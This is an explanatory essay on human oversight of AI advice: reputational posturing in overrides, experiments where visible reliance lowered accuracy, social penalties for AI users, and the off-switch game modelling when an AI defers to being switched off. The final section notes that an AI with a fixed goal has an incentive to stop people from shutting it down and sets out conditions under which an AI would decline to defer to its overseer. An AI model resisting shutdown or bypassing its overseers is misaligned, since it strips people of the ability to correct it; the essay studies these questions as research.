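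People can also reject human advice to look skilled. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, found that decision-makers who care about their reputations contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often. Advisers slant their recommendations to allow for this, even if they care only about the outcome. Some decision-makers avoid consulting advisers even when the advice is free.

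### What posturing does to the record

Before the outcome is known, an observer of the treasury example would draw these conclusions from a worker's choice:

| | Before the choice | After an override | After an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the AI is wrong, efficient use | 20% | 69% | 13% |
| Chance the AI is wrong, with posturing | 20% | 49% | 10% |
| Chance the worker is high-skill, efficient use | 50% | 100% | 43% |
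| Chance the worker is high-skill, with posturing | 50% | 52% | 49% |

Posturing makes overrides weaker evidence that the AI is wrong and acceptances slightly stronger evidence that it is right. The overrides that low-skill workers add are correct 27% of the time, compared with 69% for high-skill workers' overrides, so overrides as a group become less reliable. Under efficient use, low-skill workers would have accepted the AI's decisions in these cases, and the AI would be wrong in only 13% of all acceptances. Because the AI is wrong in 27% of the cases that posturing removes from this group, the remaining acceptances are more reliable.

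When workers use the AI efficiently, they override 45% of its errors (the catch rate) and 5% of its correct forecasts (the false-alarm rate). Posturing raises these rates to 62% and 16%. The ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate falls from nine to less than four, so an override is weaker evidence that the AI was wrong. Workers also let through fewer errors, 38% instead of 55%.

The manager loses much more information than the developer. High-skill workers override in 26% of all cases and low-skill workers in 24%, so he can learn almost nothing about skill from the choice alone and has to wait for the outcome. The developer can still treat an override as a sign of a possible error, since the probability of an error is about one in two when a worker overrides, compared with one in five overall.

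Angelova and colleagues found that judges' override rates did not predict how well they performed, which would be consistent with such an equilibrium but also with many other explanations.

### A more accurate algorithm

Weitzner also proves that low-skill workers follow a more accurate algorithm more often, because a hunch that contradicts it is less likely to be right. Varying α in the example gives:

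| AI's accuracy | Low-skill workers follow it when they disagree | Workers using the AI | Efficient use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22% | 76% | 80% |
| 80% | 45% | 79.5% | 85% |
| 85% | 54% | 82% | 87.5% |

Posturing declines as the AI improves, yet the workers go from being six points more accurate than the AI to three points less accurate. The company gets only a fraction γ of the accuracy the AI could add to unaided forecasts. With an 80% accurate AI, accuracy could rise ten points, from 75% to 85%, but it rises only about 4.5.

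Weitzner's model does not apply once the AI is more accurate than the best workers, as in the eardrum study, where it was more accurate than even the professors. Workers less accurate than the AI should not override it on an ordinary hunch, so if they used it efficiently, overriding would not indicate skill. An overseer can still improve on the AI's decision if she has information about a particular case that the AI lacks.

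### When people do not know how good they are

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models the opposite behaviour, in which managers who worry about their reputations copy other managers' investments. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) restate the model in a comment of the same title. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers receive an informative signal about the investment, dumb managers receive noise, and no manager knows which kind she is. The labour market later compares each decision with how the investment turned out. The second manager may therefore copy the first regardless of her own signal.

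In the treasury example, overrides disappear if workers do not know their own skill, even when all the accuracies stay the same. Each worker knows only that an average hunch is right 75% of the time, which means that a hunch contradicting the algorithm is right 43% of the time. If the manager expected honest reports, a worker with such a hunch could expect the manager's estimate of her skill to be 37% after overriding and 43% after following. She would therefore follow, and so would every other worker whose hunch contradicted the algorithm.

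Overriding has lost its appeal because disagreeing with a good algorithm is in itself a sign of low skill. High-skill workers and the algorithm are both usually right, so they usually agree. High-skill workers' hunches contradict the algorithm in 26% of cases, compared with 44% for low-skill workers. The eardrum study has a similar pattern: the professors' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 25% of readings and the residents' in 42%. In Weitzner's equilibrium, low-skill workers know they are less skilled and follow the algorithm in nearly half of the cases where they disagree with it. This lowers their override rate to that of high-skill workers, so an override no longer suggests low skill.

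Ottaviani and Sørensen show that managers can herd even if their mistakes are independent, except when the prior odds on the investment are such that a signal reveals nothing about the ability of the manager who receives it. Scharfstein and Stein had thought that herding required smart managers to make some of the same mistakes, so that two contradictory signals would suggest that at least one manager was dumb. If an algorithm takes the first manager's place and accuracies are symmetric, as here, workers herd whenever α is higher than the average accuracy of their hunches.

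Shared mistakes may still matter more with AI than with a colleague. Weitzner mentions that developers often train algorithms on experts' assessments. Such an algorithm could pick up mistakes that skilled people in particular make, and a worker who contradicted it would look even less skilled.

Conformity is harmless in the treasury example, where the average hunch is worse than the algorithm, but it does damage when one mistake is worse than the other, because people who only want to look right have no reason to consider how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the second manager has seen the first one invest, has received a bad signal herself, and puts the chance of success at 60%. Investing is more likely to look right than staying out. But if a failure loses twice what a success gains, the investors lose money on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2). Similarly, a doctor who only wants to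 agree with the eventual diagnosis would accept an AI's "no disease" when the risk of disease is 40%, even if the disease is dangerous to miss.

### When one choice hides the result

In these models, the observer eventually learns the right answer, whatever the overseer chose. That isn't true of many real decisions. For example, if a doctor overrides an AI's proposal to operate, nobody finds out whether the operation would have worked.

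Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, model an adviser who recommends either a risky project or a safe alternative. Nobody, including the adviser, knows her ability. A risky project succeeds or fails in public, whereas safe advice produces no evidence about her and leaves her reputation unchanged.

In their numerical example, a failure loses as much as a success gains, so she ought to recommend any project with at least a 50% chance of success. If the market expects her to do so, their formulas imply that a success raises the market's estimate of the chance that she has high ability from 50% to 56%, and a failure lowers it to 40%. For a project with exactly a 50% chance of success, the estimate would average 48%. Safe advice leaves it at 50%, so she prefers to give safe advice.

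The market's reactions are correct on average. Most risky projects that reach it were better than borderline, and 62.5% of them succeed, which brings the average estimate back to 50%. But the market cannot see that this project was borderline. In equilibrium, the adviser therefore demands a 52.5% chance of success and recommends the risky option in 45% of cases instead of 50%. She does this even though she shares the organisation's goals and is not averse to risk.

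Such caution could raise or lower the override rate, depending on what the AI proposes. The cautious choice is to override a proposal to operate but accept a proposal to wait. A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so a bail judge who fears a visible mistake has reason to accept advice to detain and override advice to release. Weitzner cites the bail judges who did worse than their algorithm as consistent with his model, but they fit it awkwardly because the manager in the model always learns the outcome. He says the model suits investment decisions only if people can tell how an investment they did not make would have done.

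Whether people know their own ability also affects whether they take too many or too few risks. The economist Bengt Holmström found that someone who is unsure of her ability takes too few risks when her payoff rises in proportion to her reputation. Chen (2015) builds on this result in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, showing that someone who privately knows her ability always takes too many. The likely reason, as with Weitzner's workers, is that when people know how good they are, taking a risk can look like confidence, so less able people have a reason to imitate it.

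Caution may also increase with status. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, an expert recommends the risky option if its chance of success is at least

reputational loss from failure / (reputational gain from success + reputational loss from failure)

A junior doctor who would gain 10 points from a success and lose 10 from a failure needs at least a 50% chance of success to justify the risk. A famous colleague who would gain only 5 and lose 15 needs 75%. Senior experts would then take fewer risks and succeed more often when they did. This depends on failure becoming relatively more damaging as reputation rises. If success becomes the more revealing result instead, senior experts take more risks. Lukyanov and Vlasova also mention that organisations act on senior experts' advice more often, but this cannot explain the result in their basic model because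 it scales the possible gain and loss equally, which leaves the required chance of success unchanged.

In an earlier working paper, *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), experts who know their own ability still become more cautious as their reputation rises. This need not conflict with Chen, because a person can take more risks than is efficient throughout her career and still take fewer later on.

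The revised version, *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), adds that better execution by the client can discourage an expert from giving advice. Suppose a favourable assessment is right 90% of the time from a good expert and 60% from a weaker one, and the two are equally likely. A project succeeds if the assessment was right and the client's execution succeeds. If execution succeeds half the time, a project failure lowers the expert's reputation from 50% to 44%. If it succeeds 80% of the time, a failure is harder to blame on the client, so her reputation falls to 35%. A project success raises it to 60% in both cases. An expert who dislikes uncertainty about her future income may therefore withhold advice that she would have given to a less diligent client.

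Lukyanov and colleagues find that the cheapest way to get cautious advisers to recommend worthwhile risks is to protect them after a failure. Success bonuses go mostly to advisers who were confident enough to recommend the project anyway, and in the paper's illustration protection costs about 39% less. A hospital could similarly promise not to hold a failed but reasonable override against a doctor. In Weitzner's setting, however, the same promise would lead to more posturing, because the possible damage from a wrong override helps restrain low-skill workers.

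### When the AI gives its reasons

When an AI explains its decision, observers can see what kind of disagreement the overseer had with it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds in *Attribution and Persuasion*. In an attention difference, the AI has detected something the person missed, such as a shadow on an X-ray. In a comprehension difference, both have seen the same things but disagree about which ones matter.

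In their model, a case has two features, and only one of them, the critical feature, indicates the true answer. The person and the AI can each miss a feature that is present, but neither sees one that is absent. Each can also be wrong about which feature is critical. Suppose the person first answers "no disease" and the AI answers "disease". If the AI points to something she missed in the feature she considers critical, she always changes her mind. If it relies on the other feature, she changes her mind only if she is poor enough at identifying the critical one. In one illustration, an AI that identifies the critical feature 77.5% of the time would persuade anyone whose own rate is about 79% or lower.

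If the AI gives only its conclusion, the person has to guess why it disagrees. Suppose she would put the chance of disease at 90% after an attention difference and 40% after a comprehension difference, and she thinks 40% of disagreements are attention differences. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%, so she accepts the AI's answer every time. If she had known the reason for each disagreement, she would have rejected the AI's answer when it came from a comprehension difference.

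If people only want to be right, hiding the AI's reasons usually makes their decisions worse, because they lose useful information. Li and colleagues show that this can change when people want to look skilled. In this part of the model, experts have perfect comprehension, other people comprehend less well than the AI, and everyone knows whether they are an expert. An evaluator sees the person's first answer, final answer and whatever the AI reveals, but not the outcome.

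When everyone can see that a disagreement with the AI is about comprehension, an expert keeps her own answer. A less skilled person would do better to accept the AI's answer, but she rejects it too because accepting would reveal her lack of skill. When the AI hides its reasons, the expert accepts its answer because she may have missed something, so the less skilled person can accept it without revealing her lack of skill. Both types act alike in each situation, so the evaluator learns nothing about skill from the choice. Weitzner's manager does learn something, mainly by seeing how the forecasts turn out.

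Hiding the reasons leads experts to accept advice that they would have been right to reject. Suppose comprehension differences are equally common for both types, and that in these cases the AI is right 70% of the time when it disagrees with less skilled people and never when it disagrees with experts. Less skilled people's accuracy then rises from 30% to 70%, while experts' accuracy falls from 100% to zero. Hiding the reasons improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 29% of overseers are experts. These percentages are illustrative, but Li and colleagues prove that the share of experts must be below some limit for the change to help.

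They also point out that hiding the reasons makes the AI less persuasive rather than more if the typical attention error is seeing something that is not there. If auditors later check decisions, experts may be able to distinguish themselves by resisting the AI, in which case hiding the reasons may not help at all.

Li and colleagues cite a study of inventory decisions by DeStefano and colleagues as possible support. People in that study followed an unexplained algorithm more often than an explained one of similar accuracy, and also performed better. In Lu's field experiment, however, loan evaluators made more accurate overrides when they could see the algorithm's reasons. Both results fit the model if the loan evaluators cared less about how their overrides looked, but neither study establishes that reputation was the cause.

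### Do workers know their skill, and must the manager see the AI's forecast?

The low-skill workers in Weitzner's model override the algorithm even though they know it is better than they are, but real low-skill workers may not know this. Li and colleagues cite Caplin and colleagues, who found that people gained little from AI assistance because they overestimated their own accuracy, and Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. In the eardrum study, however, the residents deferred to the AI more readily than the more accurate professors did, which suggests some awareness of their own limits.

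Overconfidence and posturing produce different patterns of overrides. If every low-skill worker in the treasury example believed that she was high-skill, she would override whenever her hunch contradicted the algorithm. Low-skill workers would override in 44% of cases, against 26% for high-skill workers, and an override would lower the chance that the worker was high-skill to 37%. With posturing, the two groups override about equally often. A company that had measured its workers' skill in some other way could therefore compare the groups' override rates to distinguish overconfidence from posturing. It would need to do so before choosing a response, because training people to recognise their limits might reduce overconfidence but would not reduce posturing.

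Weitzner's other important assumption is that the manager sees the algorithm's forecast. If only the worker sees it, the manager cannot tell an override from an acceptance and has to judge her on results. A low-skill worker then does best by following the algorithm, because that makes her right most often. In the example, accuracy returns to 85%. But the manager learns less about her skill, because he cannot see when she overrode the algorithm and was right. A correct forecast raises his estimate of the probability that she is high-skill to 53%, and a wrong one lowers it to 33%.

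Li and colleagues likewise find that letting people consult an AI privately can improve their decisions. Lukyanov and colleagues find that confidentiality can also help cautious advisers. When outsiders learn that an internal reviewer has vetoed a risky project, the adviser's reputation suffers as much as it would from a failure. The damage is smaller if outsiders cannot tell a veto from safe advice. Confidentiality has this advantage only when advisers still need encouragement. In their example, a confidential reviewer who catches about 5% of bad projects is enough to remove that need at the level of risk-taking the organisation would choose.

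Weitzner considers some alternatives to hiding the algorithm's forecast from the manager. The company could withhold it from the worker until she has submitted her own. Workers would then forecast honestly, but their accuracy would drop to 75%. The manager could then replace every worker's forecast with the algorithm's and get 80% accuracy, but he would lose the benefit of the high-skill workers' better judgement. A guaranteed long-term wage would remove the reason to posture, but it might attract mainly low-skill applicants, and high-skill workers could still leave for a better offer.

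Keeping the forecast from the manager is difficult in practice because the people who maintain an algorithm need to see what it produces. In the case of the doctor with the eardrum images, the hospital manager would see her final diagnoses and her patients' outcomes, while only the developer would receive the list of overrides. The doctor would also have to believe that the manager will never see that list. Weitzner warns that a company that has promised to keep the algorithm's forecasts private may be tempted to look at them later to find out who is skilled.

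## Experiments on overseers who know they are being watched

Researchers can test for reputational concerns by letting an observer see some people's overrides and acceptances but not other people's. The economist David Almog did this twice with the same task. In a video-call experiment, the observer had no influence over anyone's pay, while in a workplace experiment, the observer's opinion could win people more work. The video-call experiment isolates a non-instrumental image concern, a dislike of looking bad even if nothing follows from it. An image concern is instrumental when a good impression leads to something else the person wants, such as a job.

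### A video call with nothing at stake

Almog recruited 220 US residents online and asked each to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each answer, participants saw the answer of an AI that they knew to be right 85% of the time. If the two differed, they could switch to the AI's answer or override it by keeping their own. Everyone received $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct.

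All participants then joined a video call of a minute or two, in which Almog told them whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew from the start that he would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review did not affect the bonus, and they only had to listen.

People who expected the review overrode the AI in 28% of disagreements, compared with 21% for the others, and their final accuracy was lower (78.2% against 80.9%). Just before the call, 42 of the 110 people expecting a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group. They were also less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the AI (38 people against 55), so some of them may have known that they were relying on it too little.

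Almog estimates that the answers people kept because of the review were right about 25% of the time, when the AI would have been right 85% of the time. The two figures can't both hold for the same images, because they add up to more than 100% and at most one of two conflicting answers is correct. The 85% is the AI's accuracy on all images, and its accuracy must be lower on those where people disagreed with it. But the drop in accuracy implies a gap of about 60 percentage points between the AI's answers and the ones people kept, so the kept answers were right at most 20% of the time.

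### A contract extension at stake

For the workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US freelancers who had done similar work through Upwork, an online labour market. They did the same task with the same AI for $10. Almog told them that 30% would get an offer to return at double the pay, and that a human resources specialist's scores would help decide who got one.

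For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only the percentage of their final answers that were correct. For the others, she also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew what the specialist would see and that she had been told to predict who would be most accurate if they did the same task again with the AI's help. Looking independent therefore should not have mattered.

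| | Video call: no review | Video call: review | Job: switching hidden | Job: switching visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 46.8% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, share of all images | 44.0% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Overrides, share of disagreements | 21% | 28% | 36% | 44% |
| Final accuracy | 80.9% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose choices were visible were no better at choosing when to override. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were not measurably more accurate. In a simulation, Almog turned a random 14% of switches into overrides among the workers whose switching was hidden. This cut the AI's contribution to their accuracy from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, nearly the same as the 20.3 points it contributed when switching was visible. The additional overrides were therefore about as useful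 for finding the AI's errors as randomly chosen ones.

The effects were similar in size in the two experiments, but this doesn't show that job prospects add little to ordinary discomfort. The workplace experiment doesn't isolate job prospects, since freelancers may also dislike looking bad to a specialist. The settings also differed, because the specialist saw anonymous profiles while participants in the video call faced a person.

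### A reassurance that did not help

Half of the workers whose switching was visible were also told that the specialist knew all candidates had passed a careful screening and had a good record on Upwork. Almog expected this message to make them worry less about how they looked, but they switched to the AI 4.6 points less often than workers whose choices were hidden. Those who didn't get the message switched 4.0 points less often. Accuracy fell by 2.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. Workers often explained in a questionnaire that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had tried to meet them by using the AI less.

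Almog also tried to find out what workers thought their reliance on the AI would reveal. After the task, workers chose one sentence praising their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement to appear in the public feedback on their Upwork profile. Among those whose reliance on the AI was hidden, 57% chose effort, 31% skill and 12% confidence. The others learned that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on the AI more than average. In that group, 26% chose confidence, and the shares for effort and skill both fell. Almog had told this group in the instructions that heavy reliance might concern employers, so the choices show what workers worried about once the subject was raised, but not how many would have worried unprompted.

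### Where the results fit Weitzner's model

Weitzner predicts that low-skill people will override an algorithm too often when a manager can see its answer, and that this will reduce accuracy. Workers in Almog's experiment overrode more often and did worse when their choices were visible. It is less clear that low skill contributed. The effects were similar across levels of education and experience on Upwork, but neither measures skill at recognising blurred images. Comparing workers by the accuracy of their first answers would test the prediction more directly.

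Weitzner's model also assumes that the best workers are more accurate than the algorithm, whereas none of Almog's workers matched the AI on their first answers. An override could still indicate skill here, because a worker who recognises more images can be sure of her answer more often.

Weitzner's model does not explain why workers whose choices were hidden also used the AI badly. If only results count, people should switch to the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right. Yet these workers were 5.9 points less accurate than the AI alone, and workers whose choices were visible were a further 2.7 points less accurate. Visibility therefore accounts for roughly a third of the total shortfall. Overconfidence could account for much of the rest, and it might be just as important in other workplaces where people override good advice, including the bail courts.

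The reassurance's failure is harder to interpret. An evaluator who already thinks a worker is good learns less from her choices, so a worker who also cares about something besides her reputation should posture less. But people in Weitzner's model care only about reputation. A favourable first impression then reduces what they can gain both from being right and from overriding, and the balance between the two need not change much. The message was also about the workers' general record, which is weak evidence of whether they can identify a blurred oven.

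The model can explain the effect of the video call only if people value a stranger's good opinion for its own sake. It also does not predict that the call would affect some ethnic groups more than others. Non-white participants reduced their switching by 9.6 points more than white participants, who hardly responded. The workplace experiment had twice as many people and found no such difference, so the result may have been due to chance or specific to face-to-face calls.

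### Workers who judge other workers

Almog's workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from people like themselves. He asked 93 of the rehired workers to score 20 real profiles of other rehired workers, each showing the person's accuracy and reliance on the AI in the first job. Evaluators were more likely to be paired with workers they scored highly, and they earned money for each correct answer their partner gave in the second job.

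Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, and each additional percentage point of switching to the AI lowered it by 0.36 points. A worker who was ten percentage points less accurate than a rival could therefore score as well by switching about 28 percentage points less often. Almog found a statistically significant effect of reliance for 70 individual evaluators, 69 of whom penalised it.

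A penalty of that size could greatly distort decisions. In Almog's model, a worker whose switching is hidden accepts the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below 85%, the AI's accuracy. If switching is visible, this cut-off falls by the penalty for reliance divided by the reward for accuracy. With the evaluators' weights, it would fall to 49%, so she would keep a first answer that she thought only 50% likely to be right.

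### Ratings of doctors and employees who use AI

Researchers studied such penalties well before the current generation of AI. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments with written scenarios, partly to test whether patients objected to the computer itself or to a doctor needing any outside advice.

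For office work, the source of the advice does seem to matter. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, found that people rated employees who got help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than those who got other help or none. People also expected to be rated this way if they used AI. In a hiring task with real incentives, evaluators who did not use AI were less likely to hire people who did. The published version, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), concludes that AI can raise productivity but harms its users socially.

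Doctors judge each other in much the same way. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues gave each of 276 clinicians at one American health system one of three descriptions of a physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used AI to verify a decision, and 3.79 when the physician relied mainly on AI to make it. The same clinicians considered AI useful for making accurate assessments, so the lower ratings did not come from a belief that the tool was worthless.

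Patients' reactions are milder. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Participants rated the doctor's competence on a five-point scale at 3.85 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.66 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis and 3.58 when the doctor used it for treatment. In another American survey experiment, *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, trust was highest when the doctor explicitly renounced AI.

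Most of these experiments compare people who use AI with people who don't, which isn't quite the choice an overseer faces. A doctor whose hospital has already installed an eardrum classifier can only choose whether to accept its answers. Almog's profiles come closer because everyone in them had used the same AI.

Observers sometimes punish overrides instead. In the study by Tacconelli and colleagues, American participants did this when the AI had recommended standard treatment. They were judging whether the decision was reasonable, not how skilled the doctor was. Following an AI could therefore make a doctor look less skilled to her colleagues, even though a jury might see her as less careful if she ignored it.

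### Are the penalties accurate?

These penalties can be part of an equilibrium only if people who rely on AI are less skilled by about as much as observers think. Whether they are depends on which skill the observer wants to judge.

If evaluators are judging the ability to work without AI, some penalty for switching to the AI's answer is justified. Among workers in Almog's study whose choices were hidden, every 100 switches produced about 78 additional correct answers. Suppose two workers both end up with 80% accuracy, but one switched on 20% of images and the other on 40%. If both gained from the AI at the average rate, their unaided accuracies were about 64% and 49%. The evaluators' penalty for the additional switches would be about seven points, less than half the difference between those unaided accuracies.

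*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in a study of logic puzzles. People systematically performed better while using AI than they later did alone. An employer who expects someone to work without AI would be right to discount results achieved with it.

Almog's evaluators earned money for predicting how accurate workers would be with the AI's help. If the first job had measured that ability perfectly, evaluators should not have penalised reliance at all. Fifty images are a noisy measure, so reliance could add some information, but it might favour either worker. The one with better unaided accuracy may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes, while the one who switches more often is making fuller use of an AI that is better than both of them. Almog doesn't report whether reliance predicted accuracy in the second job, and even that comparison might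 be inconclusive because each worker classified only ten images there.

The experiments with written descriptions cannot show whether the lower ratings reflect prejudice or inference, because an invented doctor has no true level of skill to compare them with. A few of the results do look more like prejudice. When the family doctor was advertised as using AI only for administration, her competence rating fell to 3.71, although such use is very weak evidence about her ability to diagnose. Participants also rated her as less empathic.

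Reviewers in another experiment read identical computer code and rated the engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed that AI had helped to write it. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, that the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Some discount for help could be reasonable, but a larger one for women would be accurate only if using AI were stronger evidence about a woman's skill than about a man's. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* proposes instead that observers see AI as a cover for the incompetence they already expect from lower-status groups.

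Observers may also be guessing how much of the work a person did. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* reports that Christoph Riedl, a professor at Northeastern University, reviewed 13 studies and found that managers marked work down once staff admitted using a chatbot, because they assumed the chatbot had done most of it. Workers could largely avoid the penalty by keeping control of the main task and explaining exactly what they had done. Even if the managers' assumption is right on average, it can be unfair to someone who did most of the work herself.

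A penalty for using AI could be roughly accurate in one country and a mistake in another, depending on whom the AI helps most. Research described by Columbia Business School found that AI-written applications and pitches made expertise harder to recognise in English-speaking countries, where the less skilled gained most from the help. In non-English-speaking countries, AI mainly helped experts express themselves, and evaluators became better at identifying them. Penalties can also become outdated. *Inspired or entitled?* points out that using AI distinguishes people less once it is standard practice.

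The remedy depends on whether managers' penalties for relying on AI are accurate. If they are not, a company can compare its workers' reliance on AI with their later accuracy and show managers the result. Workers who believed that managers had changed their minds would then have less reason to override good advice. If the penalties are accurate, the comparison would only confirm them, and the company would have to change what managers can see or what they reward.

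## What an override tells the AI about the human's preferences

The freelancers in Almog's workplace experiment had a reason to use overrides to impress an observer, because the observer's opinion affected their prospects. Now suppose the observer is the AI itself, and its developers have built it to pursue whatever the overseer wants. The overseer gains nothing by impressing it, but her choice still shows whether she wanted the proposed action. An AI that expects to learn this has a reason to let her choose.

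### The off-switch game

An AI with a fixed goal has an incentive to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that incentive. In their game, the AI is considering an action worth U to the overseer. She knows U, while the AI has only probabilities for it. The AI moves first and has three options:

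- It can act without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it proposes and waiting. If she accepts, the result is worth U. If she overrides by switching the AI off, it is worth 0.

The AI and the overseer always receive the same payoff. If she makes no mistakes, she accepts when U is positive and overrides when it is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is at least as much as either acting or switching off is worth, because deferring has the same result as acting when U is positive and as switching off when U is negative.

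Suppose an AI assistant could book a hotel for its overseer. It estimates a 70% chance that she would like the hotel, which is worth +10, and a 30% chance that she would hate it, which is worth −20. Booking without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The difference of 6 is the value of the information in her choice. It equals 0.3 × 20, the average loss her overrides prevent, and it is the most the AI should be willing to give up to learn her choice before acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this value is never negative when the overseer makes no mistakes. It is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

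The gain from deferring can still be tiny. Suppose the AI's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1, so that acting is worth 1. Deferring is worth 4.5 if the standard deviation is 10, 1.08 if it is 1, and 1.004 if it is 0.5. An AI that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring.

An override in this game reveals only that U is negative for one proposed action. It doesn't show how bad the action would have been, or why. The overseer may dislike the hotel, or she may know that it has closed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an AI with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences might need correcting, because she could know a fact that it lacks. (The reverse case, an AI that knows something the overseer doesn't, needs a partially observable version of the game.)

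### When the overseer makes mistakes

Suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with the same probability x whether the hotel is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 7(1 − x) − 6x, or 7 − 13x. Booking without asking is worth 1, so deferring is better if x is below 6/13, or about 0.46.

| Overseer's error rate | Value of deferring | Chance the hotel is bad after an override | Chance the hotel is bad after an acceptance | AI's best option |
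|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 100% | 0% | Defer |
| 20% | 4.4 | 63% | 10% | Defer |
| 40% | 1.8 | 39% | 22% | Defer |
| 50% | 0.5 | 30% | 30% | Act |

With a 40% error rate, the hotel is still more likely to be good than bad after an override. The AI should still obey, because a bad hotel does twice as much harm as a good one does good, so booking is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad one is below a third. At an error rate of 46%, the limit for deferring, an override raises that chance to a third. Deferring is therefore worthwhile as long as an override would change the AI's decision about booking.

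At 50%, the overseer's decisions are no better than coin tosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an overseer to lightning, which may switch the AI off but gives it no information about U. Their example of a very poor overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car should be nearly certain that driving safely to preschool is right, and the child has little ability to judge, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

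The same rule works with a separate catch rate, d, and false-alarm rate, f. Deferring beats acting if 6d is greater than 7f, so d must be more than 7/6 times f. Signal detection theory would give the overseer the same threshold for her own evidence, (0.7/0.3) × (10/20) = 7/6.

Ordinary overseers are often good enough by this standard. With the rates from Berger and colleagues' datasets (45% and 18%), deferring over the hotel would be worth 2.4. But a more accurate AI needs a better overseer. The doctors in the eardrum study were 9 to 17 times as likely to override the classifier when it was wrong as when it was right. The loan example required a ratio of 19, given that the AI erred in 5% of cases and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Such an AI would do better not to ask these doctors. If missing an error were three times as bad as a needless override, the required ratio would drop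 to about 6 and the AI should ask. An AI should never defer to a bail judge whose catch rate is below her false-alarm rate.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability of acceptance at 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable overseer. With β at 10, she would wrongly reject a good hotel 27% of the time and wrongly accept a bad one 12% of the time. Deferring to her would be worth 4.4, the same as with a uniform error rate of 20%. Her acceptances would be better evidence than under the uniform rate, since an accepted hotel would have a 7% chance of being bad instead of 10%. Her overrides would be worse evidence, since a rejected hotel would have a 58% chance of being bad instead of 63%.

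For bell-shaped beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula:

gain from deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of a reversal

Responsiveness is how quickly, on average, the probability of acceptance rises with U. A reversal is any case where the overseer chooses the opposite of what the AI would have done. The first term is what the AI gains because reversals aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were.

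Developers can strengthen an AI's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain about what the overseer wants, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of their model where the AI first receives a noisy indication of the overseer's preferences. The AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. The loss from excess uncertainty was sharper when the AI had eight possible actions than when it had one.

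### Five numbers and a human who wants the opposite

Game theory normally assumes that players choose what is best for them, so an overseer who makes mistakes does not fit easily. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) therefore models her as one of two types, selected by chance. One wants what is good for the overseer, and the other wants the opposite. Since she has only two options, wanting the opposite leads to the same choice as making a mistake.

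Chance also determines whether the action is good or bad, which makes four possible situations. In two of them the AI and the overseer have the same interests, and in the other two their interests are opposed. The AI does not know which situation it is in. According to Wängberg and colleagues, it needs only five numbers to choose: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the probability that the overseer chooses correctly in each case. The last two are 1 − f and d. For the hotel and an overseer with a 20% error rate, deferring is worth

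0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4

as before. (The theorem as printed has the probability of a correct choice in the second term, where the proof has the probability of a mistake. The proof is right.)

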